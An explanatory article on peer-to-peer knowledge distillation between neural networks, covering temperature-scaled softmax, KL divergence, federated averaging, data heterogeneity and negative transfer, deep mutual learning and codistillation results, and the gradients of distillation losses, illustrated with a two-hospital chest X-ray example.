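# Peer-to-peer knowledge distillation between neural networks and its use across parties with private data

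## Peer distillation and the terms needed to follow it

Peer distillation trains two or more neural networks at the same time, with each network learning partly from its own data and partly from the probabilities that the other networks predict. Each network is a *peer* that both teaches and learns. The method descends from knowledge distillation, which compresses a large trained network into a small one. Beyond compression, peer distillation lets organisations that cannot pool their data learn from one another, because their networks need to match only in what they predict. The networks may differ in design, and each organisation keeps its own data.

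Suppose two hospitals each train a network to read chest X-rays. Hospital A treats many heart patients, whose lungs often fill with fluid. Hospital B runs a screening programme, so most of its images show healthy lungs or mild disease. Privacy law stops them from exchanging images, and their engineers chose different kinds of network. Each hospital is a *participant*, meaning a party that holds private data and trains its own model. Both can still run their networks on one X-ray from a public collection, which a radiologist labelled as pneumonia. Invented but typical outputs might look like this:

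| | Pneumonia | Fluid | Healthy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital A, raw scores | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Hospital A, probabilities | 0.867 | 0.117 | 0.016 |
| Hospital B, raw scores | 2.4 | 0 | 1.4 |
| Hospital B, probabilities | 0.686 | 0.062 | 0.252 |

Both networks rank pneumonia first, so if the hospitals exchanged only their top answers, neither would learn anything. The networks differ in the rest of each row. From A's row, B's network can learn that this pneumonia looks more like fluid than like a healthy lung. From B's row, A's network can learn that the image looks fairly close to healthy. It is less clear whether either network should move towards the other. B's network may be less confident because B has seen mild pneumonias that A has never treated, or it may simply be weak.

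### From raw scores to a loss

The raw scores are *logits*. A function called softmax turns them into probabilities, and a number called the *temperature*, $T$, controls how spread out those probabilities are. For logits $z_1, \dots, z_C$ over $C$ classes, the probability of class $c$ is

$$p_c = \frac{\exp(z_c/T)}{\sum_{j=1}^{C}\exp(z_j/T)}.$$

The table uses $T=1$, the ordinary setting. At $T=2$, hospital A's probabilities become 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. The order stays the same, but "healthy" rises from under 2% to 9%. The full set of probabilities is called a *soft prediction*, as opposed to a single label. In *Rethinking Knowledge Distillation in Collaborative Machine Learning*, Han, Huang and colleagues (2025) write that a low temperature makes the soft prediction resemble a plain label, while a very high one shifts the learner's training towards irrelevant classes.

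Training needs a number that says how wrong a prediction is. The usual one is *cross-entropy*. For a target distribution $q$ and a prediction $p$,

$$H(q,p) = -\sum_c q_c \log p_c.$$

When the target is a label, $q$ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others, so the sum reduces to minus the logarithm of the probability given to the correct class. With natural logarithms, hospital A's loss on the pneumonia image is $-\log 0.867 = 0.14$ and hospital B's is $-\log 0.686 = 0.38$. These losses don't depend on how either network divides the remaining probability between fluid and healthy.

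To compare two soft predictions, most methods use the *KL divergence* (short for Kullback–Leibler):

$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p) = \sum_c q_c \log\frac{q_c}{p_c}.$$

KL divergence is zero when the two distributions agree and positive otherwise, and its value depends on which one is the target. With A as the target and B as the prediction, it is 0.23; with the roles swapped, it is 0.50. The difference comes from the "healthy" class, which has probability 0.016 under A and 0.252 under B. The formula weights each class by the target's probability, so this disagreement has a large effect when B is the target and little effect when A is. Cross-entropy equals KL divergence plus the target's own spread, $H(q,q)$. With A as the target, the cross-entropy is 0.67, of which 0.44 is A's spread and 0.23 is the divergence. If the target stays fixed, changing B does not affect the 0.44, so minimising cross-entropy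 is equivalent to minimising KL divergence.

A *distillation loss* is any term in a training objective that penalises a model for differing from another model's predictions.

### One-way distillation

Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, gave the technique its name and its standard form. A large network, the teacher, trains first and then stays fixed. A second network, the student, trains to match the teacher's soft predictions at a raised temperature, and usually the true labels as well. Freire, Andrade and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Knowledge Distillation in Federated Learning*, write the student's objective as

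$$L = (1-\alpha)\,H(y,\,p_S) + \alpha\,T^2\,\mathrm{KL}\!\left(p_{\text{teacher}}^{(T)}\,\big\|\,p_S^{(T)}\right),$$

where $y$ is the label, $p_S$ the student's prediction at temperature 1, the superscript $(T)$ marks predictions at the raised temperature, and $\alpha$ between 0 and 1 sets the balance. The factor $T^2$ keeps the second term from fading as the temperature rises.

The probabilities a teacher network gives to wrong classes are useful because they show which things the network treats as similar. In Hinton and colleagues' example, a good network shown a photograph of a BMW gives "garbage truck" a tiny probability, but one many times larger than it gives "carrot". The label "BMW" doesn't contain this information about similarity, which is much of what a network needs to handle new images. The probabilities of wrong classes also differ between images of the same class. For one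 handwritten 2, the teacher might put the chance of a 3 at one in a million and the chance of a 7 at one in a billion, while for another 2 the two values might be swapped. Numbers that small barely affect the loss, so distillation uses a temperature to make them larger. Dividing the logits by a temperature of 3 takes the cube root of every ratio between probabilities. For the first 2, the odds against a 3 then fall from a million to one to a hundred to one, and the odds against a 7 fall from a billion to one to a thousand to one.

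On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, a large "teacher" network made 67 test errors. A smaller "student" network made 146 when trained on labels alone, and 74 when it also matched the teacher's soft predictions at temperature 20. This comparison slightly overstates the benefit of distillation, because the student trained on labels alone had no protection against overfitting. But the teacher, unlike the student, had trained on slightly shifted copies of the digits, so some of its tolerance for shifts must have passed to the student through the soft predictions.

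Two further experiments in the paper bear more directly on the hospitals. In the first, Hinton and colleagues removed every 3 from the student's training images. The student could learn about 3s only from the small probabilities that the teacher gave that class on images of other digits. It misread 133 of the 1,010 threes in the test set. Raising a single number, the student's bias for that class, reduced the errors to 14. The researchers chose the size of that correction on the test set itself, so 14 is a best case. Even so, a network can learn to recognise a class it has never seen from the probabilities another network gives that class on other examples. A hospital with no cases of a rare disease would hope to train its network to recognise the disease in this way.

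In the second experiment, a speech-recognition network trained on 3% of the available recordings reached 44.5% accuracy with labels and 57.0% with soft predictions from a model trained on the full set. The same network trained on all the recordings reached 58.9%, so the soft predictions gave the student most of the accuracy it would have gained from the recordings it never received. The teacher had trained on more of the same kind of speech than the student, whereas two hospitals that exchange predictions have no guarantee that the other's model has trained on more data like their own.

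Peer distillation also works without a fully trained teacher network. *Deep Mutual Learning* (Zhang, Xiang and colleagues, 2017) introduced a version in which all the networks start untrained and each learns to match the others' outputs, which change as training proceeds.

### Why not average the networks?

The better-known way to train across parties without moving data is federated learning by parameter averaging. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, called their algorithm FedAvg. A central server sends the current network to a random selection of participants. Each one trains it for a while on its private data and returns the changed parameters, the numbers inside the network that training adjusts. The server then averages them in proportion to how much data each participant holds,

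$$w_{\text{new}} = \sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}\,w_k,$$

so a hospital with 3,000 images counts three times as much as one with 1,000. The server sends the average out again, and the cycle repeats.

The formula adds the first parameter of one network to the first parameter of the next, the second to the second, and so on. If the hospitals use different architectures, parameters in the same position don't play the same role, and the networks usually don't even have the same number of parameters. Averaging can fail even when the architectures are identical. McMahan and colleagues trained two copies of a digit-reading network on 600 images each. On the full training set, the average of the two beat both copies when they had started from the same random values, but was much worse than either when they had started from different ones. One likely reason is that the units inside a network have no fixed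 order, so two networks can hold similar knowledge in different places.

Hospitals often would not agree on one architecture, though in principle they could. *Graph-Based Dynamic Expert Selection for Personalized Federated Learning* (Mueller and Street, 2026) gives two reasons: the best kind of model depends on how much data a hospital has and what those data look like, and institutions tend to pick models to suit their own requirements. Sharing predictions avoids the problem, because any two classifiers with the same list of classes produce rows that can be compared class by class, as in the table above.

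### Data heterogeneity

Predictions that line up can still mislead. *Data heterogeneity* is the difference between the distributions from which participants' private data come, and the survey *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (2019) separates five forms of it. In hospital terms:

- The images differ, for instance because the scanners do, but the same image would get the same diagnosis anywhere.
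- The diseases are the same but their frequencies differ.
- The same disease looks different, as pneumonia does in children and adults.
- The same image gets a different label, because radiologists apply different criteria.
- One hospital has far more data than another.

The fourth form is the most obvious obstacle. If two hospitals define "pneumonia" differently, even a network that makes no mistakes at one will teach the other's network some wrong answers. Differences in how common each disease is cause a subtler version of this problem. Suppose an image is four times as likely to come from a tuberculosis patient as from a pneumonia patient. Where the two diseases are equally common, the correct probability of tuberculosis is 80%. Where only one patient in twenty has tuberculosis, it is about 17%. Even if both networks were perfectly calibrated for their own patients, training each to match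 the other's predictions would make both worse.

### Gaining and losing

Judging whether a participant gained from peer distillation requires a baseline. The *local-only baseline* is the result a participant gets by training alone on its own data. The *pooled baseline* is the result the same model would get if all the private data were in one place. *Federated Learning for Computationally-Constrained Heterogeneous Devices* (Pfeiffer, Rapp and colleagues, 2023) describes these as natural lower and upper bounds on accuracy.

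For an individual participant neither one is really a bound. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* has an extreme case in which every participant's data carry a single label. A local model then scores perfectly by always giving the same answer, while one model for everybody may struggle. So local-only training can beat pooled training. It can also beat collaboration, and this is *negative transfer*: an exchange that leaves a participant worse than its local-only baseline. Mueller and Street write the gain of participant $i$ as

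$$\Delta_i = \mathrm{Acc}_i(\text{after collaboration}) - \mathrm{Acc}_i(\text{alone}),$$

with both accuracies measured on that participant's own kind of data. Negative transfer means $\Delta_i < 0$.

Peer distillation commonly leaves some participants worse off than if they had stayed out, and an average score can hide this. Mueller and Street tested several methods on intensive-care records from 50 US hospitals, where the task was to predict deaths in hospital. In one method, each hospital's model and a small shared model distil into each other. This raised the mean balanced accuracy, which gives deaths and survivals equal weight, from 66.2 to 68.1, but left 32% of the hospitals more than half a point worse off than if they had not taken part.

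Parameter averaging can also leave participants with worse models. Kabgere and SS (2026), in *Structural Negative Transfer in Federated Graph Neural Networks*, examined each participant's results and found that one with unusually structured data lost more than half its achievable accuracy by joining. In *Optimizing the Collaboration Structure in Cross-Silo Federated Learning* (2023), when class frequencies or the meaning of labels differed between participants, more than half of them ended up with a model worse than the one they had trained alone. Most of these had little data, although such participants have the most reason to join.

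### Three choices that separate the methods

The first choice is the set of inputs on which the networks compare predictions. The hospitals above used a public dataset, meaning inputs that every participant may see. The images need no labels, but they do need to be relevant. Li, Gou and colleagues (2024) warn in *Federated Distillation* that accuracy can fall when the public data differ from the participants' own. Hinton and colleagues' digit experiment suggests that some mismatch is tolerable. A student that saw only 7s and 8s misread 47.3% of all test digits, but correcting its biases for those two classes reduced this to 13.2%. Where no suitable public data exist, participants can generate artificial inputs, or send each other whole models and compare predictions on their own private images. Freire and colleagues found artificial or partly artificial inputs in 77% of the 51 studies they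 reviewed, but their search terms favoured papers about synthetic data, so the share across the field is probably lower.

The second is what the participants send. Of those 51 studies, 27 sent logits, 13 sent probabilities, 8 sent features from inside the network and 3 sent something else. Predictions usually take less data to send than the network does. For 5,000 public images and three classes, a hospital sends 15,000 numbers per round, compared with about 1.7 million for one of the modest image networks that McMahan and colleagues averaged. This advantage shrinks as the number of classes grows. Hinton and colleagues' speech network had 85 million parameters and 14,000 output classes, so full predictions on 10,000 inputs would come to 140 million numbers, more than the number of parameters in the network.

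The third is who combines the predictions. In FedMD, an early method for participants with different architectures, a server averages them and returns the result. Han and colleagues also describe hierarchical arrangements, with intermediate layers between participants and server, and decentralised ones with no server at all. In *gossip*, one decentralised form, pairs of participants exchange directly. Whoever does the combining has to produce a *consensus target*, a single soft prediction for everyone to learn from:

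$$\bar p(x) = \sum_k w_k\, p_k(x), \qquad \sum_k w_k = 1.$$

With equal weights, the two hospitals' consensus on the pneumonia image is 0.776 for pneumonia, 0.090 for fluid and 0.134 for healthy. "Healthy" ranks second, although hospital A, which has seen far more cases of fluid than hospital B, ranked it last.

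## Training networks together on the same data

In the simplest setting for peer distillation, all the networks train on the same labelled images. No data is private, so no network can gain from examples that only another has seen. Zhang and colleagues designed deep mutual learning for this setting. They described it in a 2017 preprint and published a revised version in 2018.

### The algorithm

Two networks start from different random parameters. Their architectures may be the same or different. Training proceeds in small steps, each on a *mini-batch*, a random sample of the training images. One step works like this:

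1. Both networks predict class probabilities for every image in the mini-batch. Call these $p_1$ and $p_2$.
2. The algorithm adjusts network 1's parameters slightly, to bring its predictions closer to the labels and to $p_2$. It treats $p_2$ as fixed.
3. Network 1 predicts the same images again with its new parameters.
4. The algorithm adjusts network 2 in the same way, with network 1's new predictions as the target.

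The losses that the two adjustments reduce are

$$L_1 = H(y,p_1) + \mathrm{KL}(p_2\,\|\,p_1), \qquad L_2 = H(y,p_2) + \mathrm{KL}(p_1\,\|\,p_2).$$

The temperature is 1 and the two terms have equal weight. If the two hospitals' networks trained this way on the pneumonia image, network A's loss would be 0.14 for the label plus 0.50 for its distance from B, a total of 0.64. Network B's loss would be 0.38 plus 0.23, a total of 0.61.

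Together, the two terms pull a network towards the midpoint between the label and its peer's prediction. A's midpoint is 0.843 for pneumonia, 0.031 for fluid and 0.126 for healthy. A gives pneumonia 0.867, so the step makes A slightly less confident in the correct answer and moves some probability to healthy. B's midpoint is 0.933, 0.059 and 0.008, so B becomes more confident. The label keeps either network from drifting far towards a mistaken peer.

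With $K$ networks, each one matches all the others:

$$L_k = H(y,p_k) + \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{l\neq k}\mathrm{KL}(p_l\,\|\,p_k).$$

Dividing by $K-1$ stops the peers from outweighing the labels as the number of peers grows. Zhang and colleagues kept each peer as a separate target because averaging them into one gave worse results.

Only the first term needs labels. When Zhang and colleagues hid some of the labels in two image datasets, they still applied the second term to the unlabelled images. This raised accuracy further, especially where labels were scarcest.

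### What each network gained

The main test used CIFAR-100, a set of small colour photographs in 100 classes, with 50,000 images for training and 10,000 for testing. The three architectures were ResNet-32 (0.5 million parameters), MobileNet (3.3 million) and the wide network WRN-28-10 (36.5 million). The table gives each network's test accuracy in per cent when trained alone and when trained with its peer.

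| Pair | First network | Gain | Second network | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-32 and ResNet-32 | 68.99 → 71.19 | 2.20 | 68.99 → 70.75 | 1.76 |
| WRN-28-10 and ResNet-32 | 78.69 → 78.96 | 0.27 | 68.99 → 70.73 | 1.74 |
| MobileNet and ResNet-32 | 73.65 → 76.13 | 2.48 | 68.99 → 71.10 | 2.11 |
| MobileNet and MobileNet | 73.65 → 76.21 | 2.56 | 73.65 → 76.10 | 2.45 |
| WRN-28-10 and MobileNet | 78.69 → 80.28 | 1.59 | 73.65 → 77.39 | 3.74 |
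| WRN-28-10 and WRN-28-10 | 78.69 → 80.28 | 1.59 | 78.69 → 80.08 | 1.39 |

The preprint by Zhang and colleagues gives the first gain as 1.20, which is a subtraction error. The published version has the correct 2.20.

All twelve networks gained accuracy, by two points on average. WRN-28-10 gained 0.27 points with a peer that was ten points less accurate, but this is weak evidence of improvement because an accuracy of 79% on 10,000 test images has a standard error of about 0.4 points. The strongest peer did not always help most. ResNet-32 gained less from WRN-28-10 than from MobileNet. *Switchable Online Knowledge Distillation* (2022) reports a related problem on the same dataset, where mutual learning broke down as the accuracy gap between the two networks widened.

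On CIFAR-10, an easier set with ten classes, the gains ranged from 0.21 to 0.85 points. On ImageNet, which has about 1.2 million training photographs in 1,000 classes, MobileNet's accuracy rose from 62.1% to 62.6% and InceptionV1's from 62.7% to 63.5%.

The largest gains came on Market-1501, where the task is to find photographs of the same pedestrian taken by different cameras. The score, mean average precision, has a maximum of 100 and is higher when correct matches rank nearer the top of the results. Two MobileNets trained together averaged 54.71, compared with 50.15 when trained alone. MobileNet reached 58.47 when trained with InceptionV1, which improved only from 63.91 to 64.42. These scores are not very stable, since the same MobileNet trained alone scored 46.07 in the preprint, about four points lower. That difference is nearly as large as the gain from adding a second MobileNet.

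Later tests by other groups gave less consistent results. *Generalization Matters* (Zhang, Xue and colleagues, 2023) reran mutual learning as a comparison for its own method. A mutually trained ResNet-32 reached 72.82% on CIFAR-100 and 94.27% on CIFAR-10. In a separate experiment in the same paper, a ResNet-32 trained on labels alone reached 72.76% and 93.26%. The comparison is loose because the two experiments may have altered the training images differently. Still, the benefit of a peer nearly disappeared on CIFAR-100, where the label-only network scored almost four points higher than its counterpart in the original mutual learning study.

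An undated article on the blog of the IT company inovex, *Deep Mutual Learning: A Critical Analysis of Online Distillation*, reports that mutual learning failed on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing images. Some networks fell to chance-level accuracy partway through training, and the loss kept pulling their peers towards these useless predictions. The best network in each group averaged 82.6% accuracy, while networks trained alone passed 89%. Lowering the learning rate, which makes each parameter adjustment smaller, and changing the optimiser stopped the collapses, but mutual learning still did not beat training alone. One company's test on an easy dataset is weak evidence against the method, but it does show how a failing peer can harm other networks even when they all have the correct labels.

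*A Benchmark Study of Neural Network Compression Methods for Hyperspectral Image Classification* (Shi, 2026) compared ways to shrink networks that classify land cover from aerial images. Eight of the methods, including deep mutual learning, needed no pre-trained teacher. Most of these eight performed better than training the same small network from scratch.

### Why untrained networks might help each other

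Zhang and colleagues argue that networks can learn from one another even when they all start with no knowledge. In their account, all the networks soon learn the right answers on the training images from the labels, but networks with different starting points differ in which wrong answers they rate as plausible. Matching one another's predictions lets them pool these estimates. KL divergence encourages this because it heavily penalises a network for giving almost no probability to a class that its peer rates as possible.

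The researchers measured the effect with *entropy*, the spread $H(p,p)$ of a prediction. With 100 classes, entropy ranges from 0 (complete certainty) to 4.6 (equal probabilities). On the CIFAR-100 training images, a ResNet-32 trained alone had an average entropy of 0.26, and one trained with a peer had 1.71.

On Market-1501, Zhang and colleagues trained a single MobileNet with a direct reward for high entropy, which spreads probability more evenly across classes. It scored 50.94, compared with 50.15 for ordinary training and 54.71 for training with a peer. The benefit of a peer therefore seems to depend on which wrong classes receive the probability, not just on how widely it is spread. The networks' internal features also need to stay different. When the researchers made the peers match these features as well, the score fell to 51.01.

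Finally, Zhang and colleagues argue that training with a peer helps a network find a wider minimum. A minimum is a set of parameter values at which the loss is low. Small changes to the parameters leave the loss low around a wide minimum but raise it steeply around a sharp one. New data shift the loss somewhat, so a network in a wide minimum should lose less accuracy on them. To test for width, they added random noise to every parameter of MobileNets trained with and without a peer. Both networks had reached the same training loss, but the noise raised the loss much more in the one trained alone.

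This last step is the least well supported, because the high entropy and the wide minimum were found in different networks. The ResNet-32 had an average entropy of 1.71 over 100 classes, which is possible only if it gave the correct class an average probability of at most about 75%. It was therefore far from certain about its own training images, whereas the MobileNets in the noise test had fitted theirs almost perfectly.

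The mutual loss doesn't itself reward spreading probability across classes. If two networks make the same prediction and both give the label a probability of 90%, each is trained toward the midpoint between the label and its peer's prediction, which is 95%, so both become more confident. With enough capacity and time, they would reach complete certainty. Peers can delay overconfidence, but something else, such as limited capacity or an early end to training, has to preserve the extra spread. *Enhancing Graph Neural Networks* (2025), which applies mutual learning to data made up of linked items, adds an explicit entropy reward to the loss.

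The width of a minimum is also hard to define. In many common networks, doubling the weights in one layer and halving those in the next leaves every prediction unchanged but changes how much a fixed amount of noise in the weights harms the predictions. *Generalization Error in Deep Learning* (2018), a review, describes work arguing that most definitions of flatness cannot directly explain why a network does well on new data, even though flatness often accompanies good performance.

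Later experiments support the explanation only in part. *DOT* (2023) found that adding a distillation loss leads to flatter minima but a worse fit to the labels, though it studied one-way distillation. Zhang, Xue and colleagues plotted the loss around pairs of mutually trained ResNet-32s and found them in two separate, sharp basins. These plots do not contradict the noise test, because they compress hundreds of thousands of parameters into two dimensions and "sharp" means sharper than the result of the researchers' own method.

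The same paper makes a more informative comparison with SAM, a method that trains a single network to seek flat minima directly. If wide minima explained the whole benefit of mutual learning, SAM should do at least as well. Mutual learning did better than SAM for four of five architectures on CIFAR-100 and two of five on CIFAR-10. Wide minima may contribute to the benefit, but there is stronger evidence that peers supply useful information about wrong classes.

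### Codistillation and old predictions

*Large Scale Distributed Neural Network Training Through Online Distillation* (Anil, Pereyra and colleagues, 2018) describes a very similar method, developed at Google to train a large model faster. Engineers normally put a copy of the model on each of many processors (GPUs), let each copy calculate an update from different examples, and average the updates. For a language model trained on Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, adding GPUs stopped helping at 128. With 256, training needed just as many steps and each step took longer. The researchers instead used a method they called *codistillation*. They ran two groups of 128 GPUs, with each group training its own model and each model also learning from the other's predictions.

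Codistillation begins with a burn-in period, during which each model learns only from the data. Early predictions carry little information and may do harm, and waiting also gives the models time to become different. The distillation loss then switches on:

$$L_i = H(y,p_i) + H\!\left(\frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{j\neq i} p_j^{\text{old}},\; p_i\right).$$

The main practical difference from deep mutual learning is that each group learns from an out-of-date copy of the other group's model. Each group occasionally saves a *checkpoint*, a copy of its model's parameters. The other group loads the checkpoint and runs it on its own training examples to get the teaching predictions. It keeps using that checkpoint until the next one arrives.

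Old predictions harm training less than old parameter updates. As training settles, a change in the parameters alters the predictions on only a few examples. Each output also stands for the same word in every copy of the network, whereas the units inside a network have no fixed order. On Common Crawl, the researchers exchanged checkpoints every 50, 100 or 250 steps. Intervals longer than 50 steps (819,200 examples) slowed learning only slightly. Organisations that cannot contact one another after every mini-batch depend on this tolerance for old predictions.

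Zhang and colleagues' Market-1501 experiments also suggest that a network does not need its peer's latest predictions. When they updated both MobileNets at the same time instead of in turn, the second network learned from slightly older predictions, but the score still rose from 54.71 to 58.46. The researchers' explanation is that peers help each other most when they have made equal progress.

Codistillation matched the best error of the 128-GPU baseline in half as many steps, and its error then fell further. Two groups of GPUs running for half as long process the same number of examples as one group running for the full time, so codistillation made full use of the second group, which had been useless for ordinary training. On ImageNet, with a burn-in of 3,000 steps, codistillation reached 75% accuracy after 5,250 steps, compared with 7,250 for the baseline.

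Anil and colleagues tested whether discouraging overconfidence in any way would produce the same improvement. They replaced the peer's predictions with a uniform distribution in one run and with overall word frequencies in another. Neither run performed as well as codistillation.

The most important experiment for organisations with private data tested codistillation with both groups training on the same text, and then with each group training on a different random part of it. Codistillation was only slightly better than the baseline when the groups used the same text, but much better when they used different parts. A model can therefore pass on something about examples its peer has never trained on, through its predictions on other examples alone.

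This is encouraging for the hospitals, but their situation is harder. Both groups drew their text at random from one collection, so there was no data heterogeneity, and each peer's predictions were equally reliable on the other's data. The groups also exchanged whole models and could run them on their own text, whereas the hospitals exchange only predictions on public images.

Codistillation also made predictions more repeatable. Two networks with the same design and data can reach the same accuracy and still disagree on many individual cases, which is a nuisance for a company that regularly retrains a model in use. On a dataset of advertising clicks, codistillation reduced the average difference between the predictions of two retrained models by 35%, from 0.029 to 0.019. Averaging the predictions of two separately trained networks reduced it to 0.022, but requires running both networks for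 every prediction.

### Whether a peer beats a fixed teacher

In tests by Zhang and colleagues, a network learned more from a peer that was still training than from the same kind of network trained in advance and then held fixed. The first two rows below show accuracy on CIFAR-100, and the last two show mean average precision on Market-1501.

| Student | Teacher or peer | Alone | Fixed teacher | Peer |
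|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-32 | WRN-28-10 | 68.99 | 69.48 | 70.73 |
| ResNet-32 | MobileNet | 68.99 | 69.12 | 71.10 |
| MobileNet | InceptionV1 | 50.15 | 52.30 | 58.47 |
| MobileNet | MobileNet | 49.87 | 50.07 | 54.13 |

Anil and colleagues repeated the test in the first row. With a fixed WRN-28-10 teacher that had reached nearly 100% accuracy on its training images, the student also reached 69.5%. With a different checkpoint of the same teacher, the student reached 70.7%, the same as with a peer. They attribute the lower result to overfitting, because a teacher that has memorised the training set gives almost all the probability to the correct class, so its predictions add little to the labels.

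Other work also suggests that a partly trained teacher can teach as well as a fully trained one, or better. In *Efficient Knowledge Distillation from Model Checkpoints* (2022), one teacher stopped halfway through training was 13.5 points less accurate on CIFAR-100 than the finished version, yet its students were as accurate in one test and almost a point more accurate in another. *On the Efficacy of Knowledge Distillation* (2019) also recommends stopping a large teacher early. *Distillation ≈ Early Stopping?* (2019) compared teachers trained for 40, 80, 120, 160 or 200 passes through the data, and the one that stopped at 80 produced the best student.

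These findings suggest why peers did so well in the original comparison. A peer is unfinished for almost all of training, so mutual learning supplies a half-trained teacher without anyone having to choose a checkpoint. Anil and colleagues expect little difference in quality between codistillation and well-tuned distillation from a fixed teacher, but they found codistillation much faster. Training two models on Common Crawl and then distilling them into a third took 27,000 steps, while codistillation reached roughly the same error in 10,000. The rerun of the original comparison covered only the first row of the table, so the larger gaps on Market-1501 remain unexplained.

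### Peers as regularisation

Zhang and colleagues compared a network trained in a pair with one trained alone, which uses about half the computation. Sodhani, Delalleau and colleagues (2020) made the computation equal in *A Closer Look at Codistillation for Distributed Training*. They used 16 GPUs to train either one ResNet-50 or a pair that learned from each other, with ImageNet as the training data.

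At first the pair did worse because it fitted the training images less closely. The researchers traced this to *regularisation*, anything that discourages a network from fitting its training data too exactly. The standard recipe already included weight decay, which steadily shrinks the parameters, and learning from a peer added more regularisation. The codistilled networks' parameters stayed closer to their starting values. When the researchers reduced weight decay during training and finally switched it off, the pair came close to the single network's 76.1%.

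With equal computation, the pair performed about as well as the single network. However, exchanging predictions instead of synchronising parameters cut traffic between the two groups by a factor of up to a thousand. A ResNet-50 takes about 800 million bits to send, while its predictions for one image take 32,000.

Codistillation, like regularisation, helped most when data were scarce. Its advantage over the single network grew as Sodhani and colleagues trained on smaller fractions of ImageNet. A regularising effect may also explain why the peer added almost nothing to the well-trained ResNet-32 in the 2023 rerun. But it cannot explain why, in the Common Crawl experiment, peers helped much more when they were trained on different text. Peers seem mainly to regularise each other when they share all their data, and to pass on additional information when they don't.

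### More than two peers

On Market-1501, Zhang and colleagues found that the average MobileNet kept improving as the group grew from two to five. Sodhani and colleagues got mixed results from larger groups. Going from two to four ResNet-50s on ImageNet made no difference. On a small German-to-English translation task, the BLEU score, which measures overlap with human translations, rose from 33.12 for one model to 33.20 for two, 33.53 for four and 33.94 for eight. On CIFAR-10, networks trained from scratch improved with up to four peers but got worse with eight.

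Sodhani and colleagues suspected that extra peers help only if they rely on different features of the input. To test this, they took the first block of a trained CIFAR-10 network, divided its 160 output channels into eight sets of 20, and gave each peer a different set, so each had a different view of every image. When the researchers froze that block, accuracy kept rising as they added peers, up to eight. When they let training change the block, the improvement nearly stopped at four, so the peers had to keep their different views during training for larger groups to help much.

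A ResNet-50 improved when it trained with the larger ResNeXt-101 and the smaller ResNet-18, but it did much better with ResNeXt-101 alone. This suggests that the benefit came from the stronger peer rather than from the different views that different architectures might provide, and that the weaker peer reduced the benefit.

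## Choosing the distillation loss

Deep mutual learning uses KL divergence at temperature 1 as its peer term, with the same weight as the label loss. Later methods change the divergence, the temperature, the weight or the quantity that the peers match. The effect of each change is easiest to see in the *gradient*, which lists how fast the loss rises as each of a network's logits rises. Training pushes a logit up if its entry in the gradient is negative and down if it is positive. Below, the "student" is whichever peer is currently learning.

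### The pull of a peer

Let the student have logits $z$ and soft prediction $p$, and let $q$ be the peer's soft prediction at the same temperature $T$, held fixed. The softmax formula gives

$$\frac{\partial \log p_c}{\partial z_k} = \frac{1}{T}\big(\mathbf{1}[c=k] - p_k\big),$$

where $\mathbf{1}[c=k]$ is 1 if $c$ and $k$ are the same class and 0 otherwise. Only the part $-\sum_c q_c \log p_c$ of the KL divergence depends on the student. Since $q$ sums to 1,

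$$\frac{\partial\,\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)}{\partial z_k} = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_c q_c\big(\mathbf{1}[c=k]-p_k\big) = \frac{p_k - q_k}{T}.$$

The label term has the same form at temperature 1, with the label $y$ in place of $q$, so its gradient is $p_k - y_k$.

Suppose the student predicts (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) for three classes, the peer predicts (0.5, 0.4, 0.1), and class 1 is correct. At temperature 1 the gradients are:

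| | Class 1 | Class 2 | Class 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label | −0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Peer | 0.2 | −0.2 | 0 |
| Sum | −0.1 | 0 | 0.1 |

The label raises the logit of class 1 and lowers the other two. The peer lowers class 1, raises class 2 and leaves class 3 unchanged, because the two networks agree on it. Compared with training on the label alone, the combined update raises class 1 a third as fast and lowers class 3 just as fast. Class 2, the only wrong class to which the peer gives a fairly high probability, stays where it is because the two effects cancel.

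When the peer also learns from the student, the label and the student push it in the same direction. Its gradients are (−0.5, 0.4, 0.1) from the label and (−0.2, 0.2, 0) from the student, which add up to (−0.7, 0.6, 0.1). On this image, the less accurate network gets a strong push towards the right answer, while the more accurate one learns more slowly but gains information about class 2.

Raising the temperature weakens the peer's pull twice over. The formula divides by $T$, and the softened predictions also lie closer together. At high temperatures, with $C$ classes and peer logits $v$,

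$$\frac{p_k-q_k}{T} \approx \frac{(z_k-\bar z)-(v_k-\bar v)}{C\,T^2},$$

where $\bar z$ and $\bar v$ are the average logits of the two networks. Multiplying the loss by $T^2$ cancels this shrinkage. The gradient then becomes exactly $T(p_k-q_k)$ at any temperature, a result that Fang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Convergence Theory of Knowledge Distillation in Asynchronous P2P Gossip Learning Network*, use as the first step of their proof.

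At temperature 3, the two predictions in the example soften to (0.458, 0.302, 0.240) and (0.398, 0.369, 0.233). Without the factor, the peer's gradient is (0.020, −0.022, 0.002), about a tenth of its former size, and the label dominates. With the factor, it is (0.182, −0.202, 0.021), close to the original. The formula for one-way distillation in the inovex article omits the factor, so raising the temperature there also weakens the teacher's influence.

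### Temperature, logits and probabilities

Some methods match logits directly, by penalising the squared difference between them. This is closely related to KL divergence at a high temperature. As $T$ grows,

$$T^2\,\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p) \;\to\; \frac{1}{2C}\sum_k \big[(z_k-\bar z)-(v_k-\bar v)\big]^2.$$

Hinton and colleagues derived the connection for logits that average zero. *A Note on Knowledge Distillation Loss Function* (2021) shows that the two sets of logits only need to have the same average. Otherwise, plain logit matching has an extra term that penalises the gap between the averages. That gap doesn't affect the predictions, because adding the same number to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged.

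Raising the temperature therefore gradually shifts the loss from matching probabilities to matching logits. The two differ most on classes that both networks nearly rule out. If one network gives a class a chance of one in ten thousand and the other one in a million, the probabilities are almost identical, but their logarithms differ by 4.6, as much as the logarithms of 0.5% and 50%. Fang and colleagues prove more generally that the distance between two sets of probabilities can be smaller than the distance between their logits by a factor that depends on the smallest probability. Matching logits makes sense if these tiny probabilities carry information about which classes are similar, as they did in Hinton and colleagues' work on digits. But if a hospital has never treated a disease, its network's logits for that disease may be nearly arbitrary, and a high temperature would make other hospitals'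 networks copy them more closely.

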